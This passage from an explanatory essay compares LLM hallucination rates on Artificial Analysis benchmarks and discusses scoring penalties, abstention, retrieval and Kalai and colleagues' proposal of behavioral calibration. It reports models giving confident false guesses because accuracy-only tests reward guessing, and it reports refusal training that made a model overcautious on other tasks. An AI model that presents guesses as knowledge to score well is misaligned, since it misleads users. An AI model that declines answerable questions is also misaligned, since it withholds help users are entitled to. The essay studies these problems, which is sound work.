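*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

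The most cautious leading models come from Google. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the current version of the test. Readers can calculate the missing numbers from the firm's published net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | False | Declined or partial | Correct share of full answers |
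|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5 and about 13 fewer false ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. If a correct answer earns one point, the two tie when a false answer loses a little less than 0.6 points, and Carbon scores higher when the penalty is larger. Argon is even more cautious, but it scores higher than Carbon only if a false answer loses more than about four points.

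The net score uses a penalty of 1, which can hide large differences. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on an older, easier version of the test. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would have given Argon about 27 points and GPT-6 Astra about 6.

A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues explain that caution can be easier for a small model, because one that can't read Māori can decline a question in that language, while one that can read a little has to assess whether it can answer correctly.

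Less guessing also doesn't always mean fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the older version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model may have known more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

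A prominent leaderboard now rewards abstention to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's main index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. With these weights, one more guess by a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its index only if the guess had a better than 58% chance of being right. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which a model gains nothing by abstaining.

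None of these figures measures performance on singletons. The questions cover professional knowledge, and much of it probably appears in many documents.

### What abstaining costs in known facts

A cautious model also withholds answers it could have given correctly. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions and got another 6% of all questions right. By default, it had withheld about a quarter of the correct answers it could give, and had avoided about ten false answers for each correct one withheld.

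Claude Opus 4.5 gave up more correct answers for each falsehood it avoided. It declined about 33% of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it had to guess, so about 27% of the additional answers were correct. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so on average both models were right to abstain. The consistency check withheld further correct answers, from 8% of those that Claude Opus 4.5 gave by default to 27% for Grok 4.

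These figures are averages over all SimpleQA questions, and the loss is probably larger for rare facts. Models recall rare facts less reliably even when they have stored them, so a check that rejects inconsistent answers will tend to reject those about rare facts first.

Partial knowledge makes some of this loss unavoidable. If a model has a 10% chance of giving the right birthday for each of 1,000 people and abstains on all of them, it withholds about 100 correct dates and avoids about 900 false ones. No confidence threshold can separate the correct dates from the false ones, since they all have the same probability.

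Developers can also train a model to abstain without a reminder in every question. Kalai and colleagues propose giving it, in the later stages of training, 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. The size of the penalty sets a confidence threshold, and the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below it. They call this goal behavioral calibration. It doesn't require the model to reproduce the frequencies of real text, so the proofs that a calibrated model must state falsehoods don't apply.

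The main difficulty is choosing which questions the model should be rewarded for declining to answer. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, but without examples of questions it should still answer, the model can become more cautious on other tasks too, as happened in the refusal training by Ha and colleagues.

A reward with a penalty should handle this better than a fixed list of refusals, because the model loses points when it declines a question it could have answered. But it trains the model to use a single confidence threshold for answering. Someone who wants a rough lead on a family tree can accept a less certain answer than a clerk filling in a death certificate, so Kalai and colleagues prefer models that can adjust to stated stakes.

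### Looking the fact up

A model with retrieval can search an external memory, such as a register of births, instead of having to choose between guessing and abstaining. It can then answer correctly about more people than it has the capacity to memorize, including people who were absent from its training data. Someone can also correct or delete a misprinted date in the register without retraining the model.

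Retrieval is consistent with Feldman's theorem. His bound applies to the whole system that makes the prediction, so the system still has to store the singletons, but it can store them in a database instead of in the parameters. An operator can then control access to each record, which helps protect privacy, but there is no protection if anyone may query the database.

Accuracy scoring also encourages a model to look things up, even though it discourages abstention. Suppose a search always finds the right answer and costs c points in time and money. With a penalty of L for errors, searching is better than answering from memory if

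(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

where p is the model's chance of being right without the search. For c = 0.05 and no penalty, the model should search whenever it is less than 95% sure. With a penalty of 3, it should search below about 99%. An overconfident model will search too seldom, so it still needs some ability to judge what it knows.

Real searches also fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, such as a birthday that nobody has published. In the example where 200 of the next 1,000 questions concern people absent from the training data, suppose a search finds 190 of their birthdays. A model can guess the other ten, and a test that measures only accuracy will still reward it for guessing, although nearly all of those dates will be false.

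Other errors come from the records or from how the model uses them. The model may find the birthday of someone else with the same name, or sources that disagree, as they do about Mother Teresa's birthday. It may also have the right documents and still write something they don't support. For this reason, Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

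### Which errors are guesses

The consistency check roughly separates false answers that a model could have recognized as guesses from those it could not. If a model answers the same question differently the second time, it had evidence that it did not know the answer. By this measure, about two thirds of the false answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were recognizable guesses. The share was about a third for Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had already declined many questions it would otherwise have guessed on.

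Scoring may explain why models give such answers anyway. By default, o4-mini behaved almost exactly as GPT-5-mini did when told to guess, answering falsely about 77% of the time and hardly ever abstaining. This fits the claim by Kalai and colleagues that models are "always in exam mode", but it does not prove that test scores caused the behavior. Pretraining alone would produce some of it, because people who write about a birthday usually give the date. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

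The remaining false answers passed the check, mostly because the model repeated them. Changing the scoring rule would help less with these, since the model would be confident in a wrong answer. A model can become confident in wrong answers as it learns to recall facts about other people, as Zucchet and colleagues observed, or because it has too little storage, as in Guo and Li's theorem. When storage is the problem, the only remedies are adding more, using an external source or abstaining on true claims as well.

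Whether a guess is honest depends on what the user asked for. A model that guesses when asked for its best guess misleads nobody. But users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so they are likely to take a date given without a caveat as something the model knows. A reply such as "I would guess autumn" would be honest and sometimes useful, but a test that marks every answer as correct, false or missing has no good way to score it.

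DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, which set a high threshold for answering. It gave three different answers, and comparing any two of them would have shown that it was guessing.
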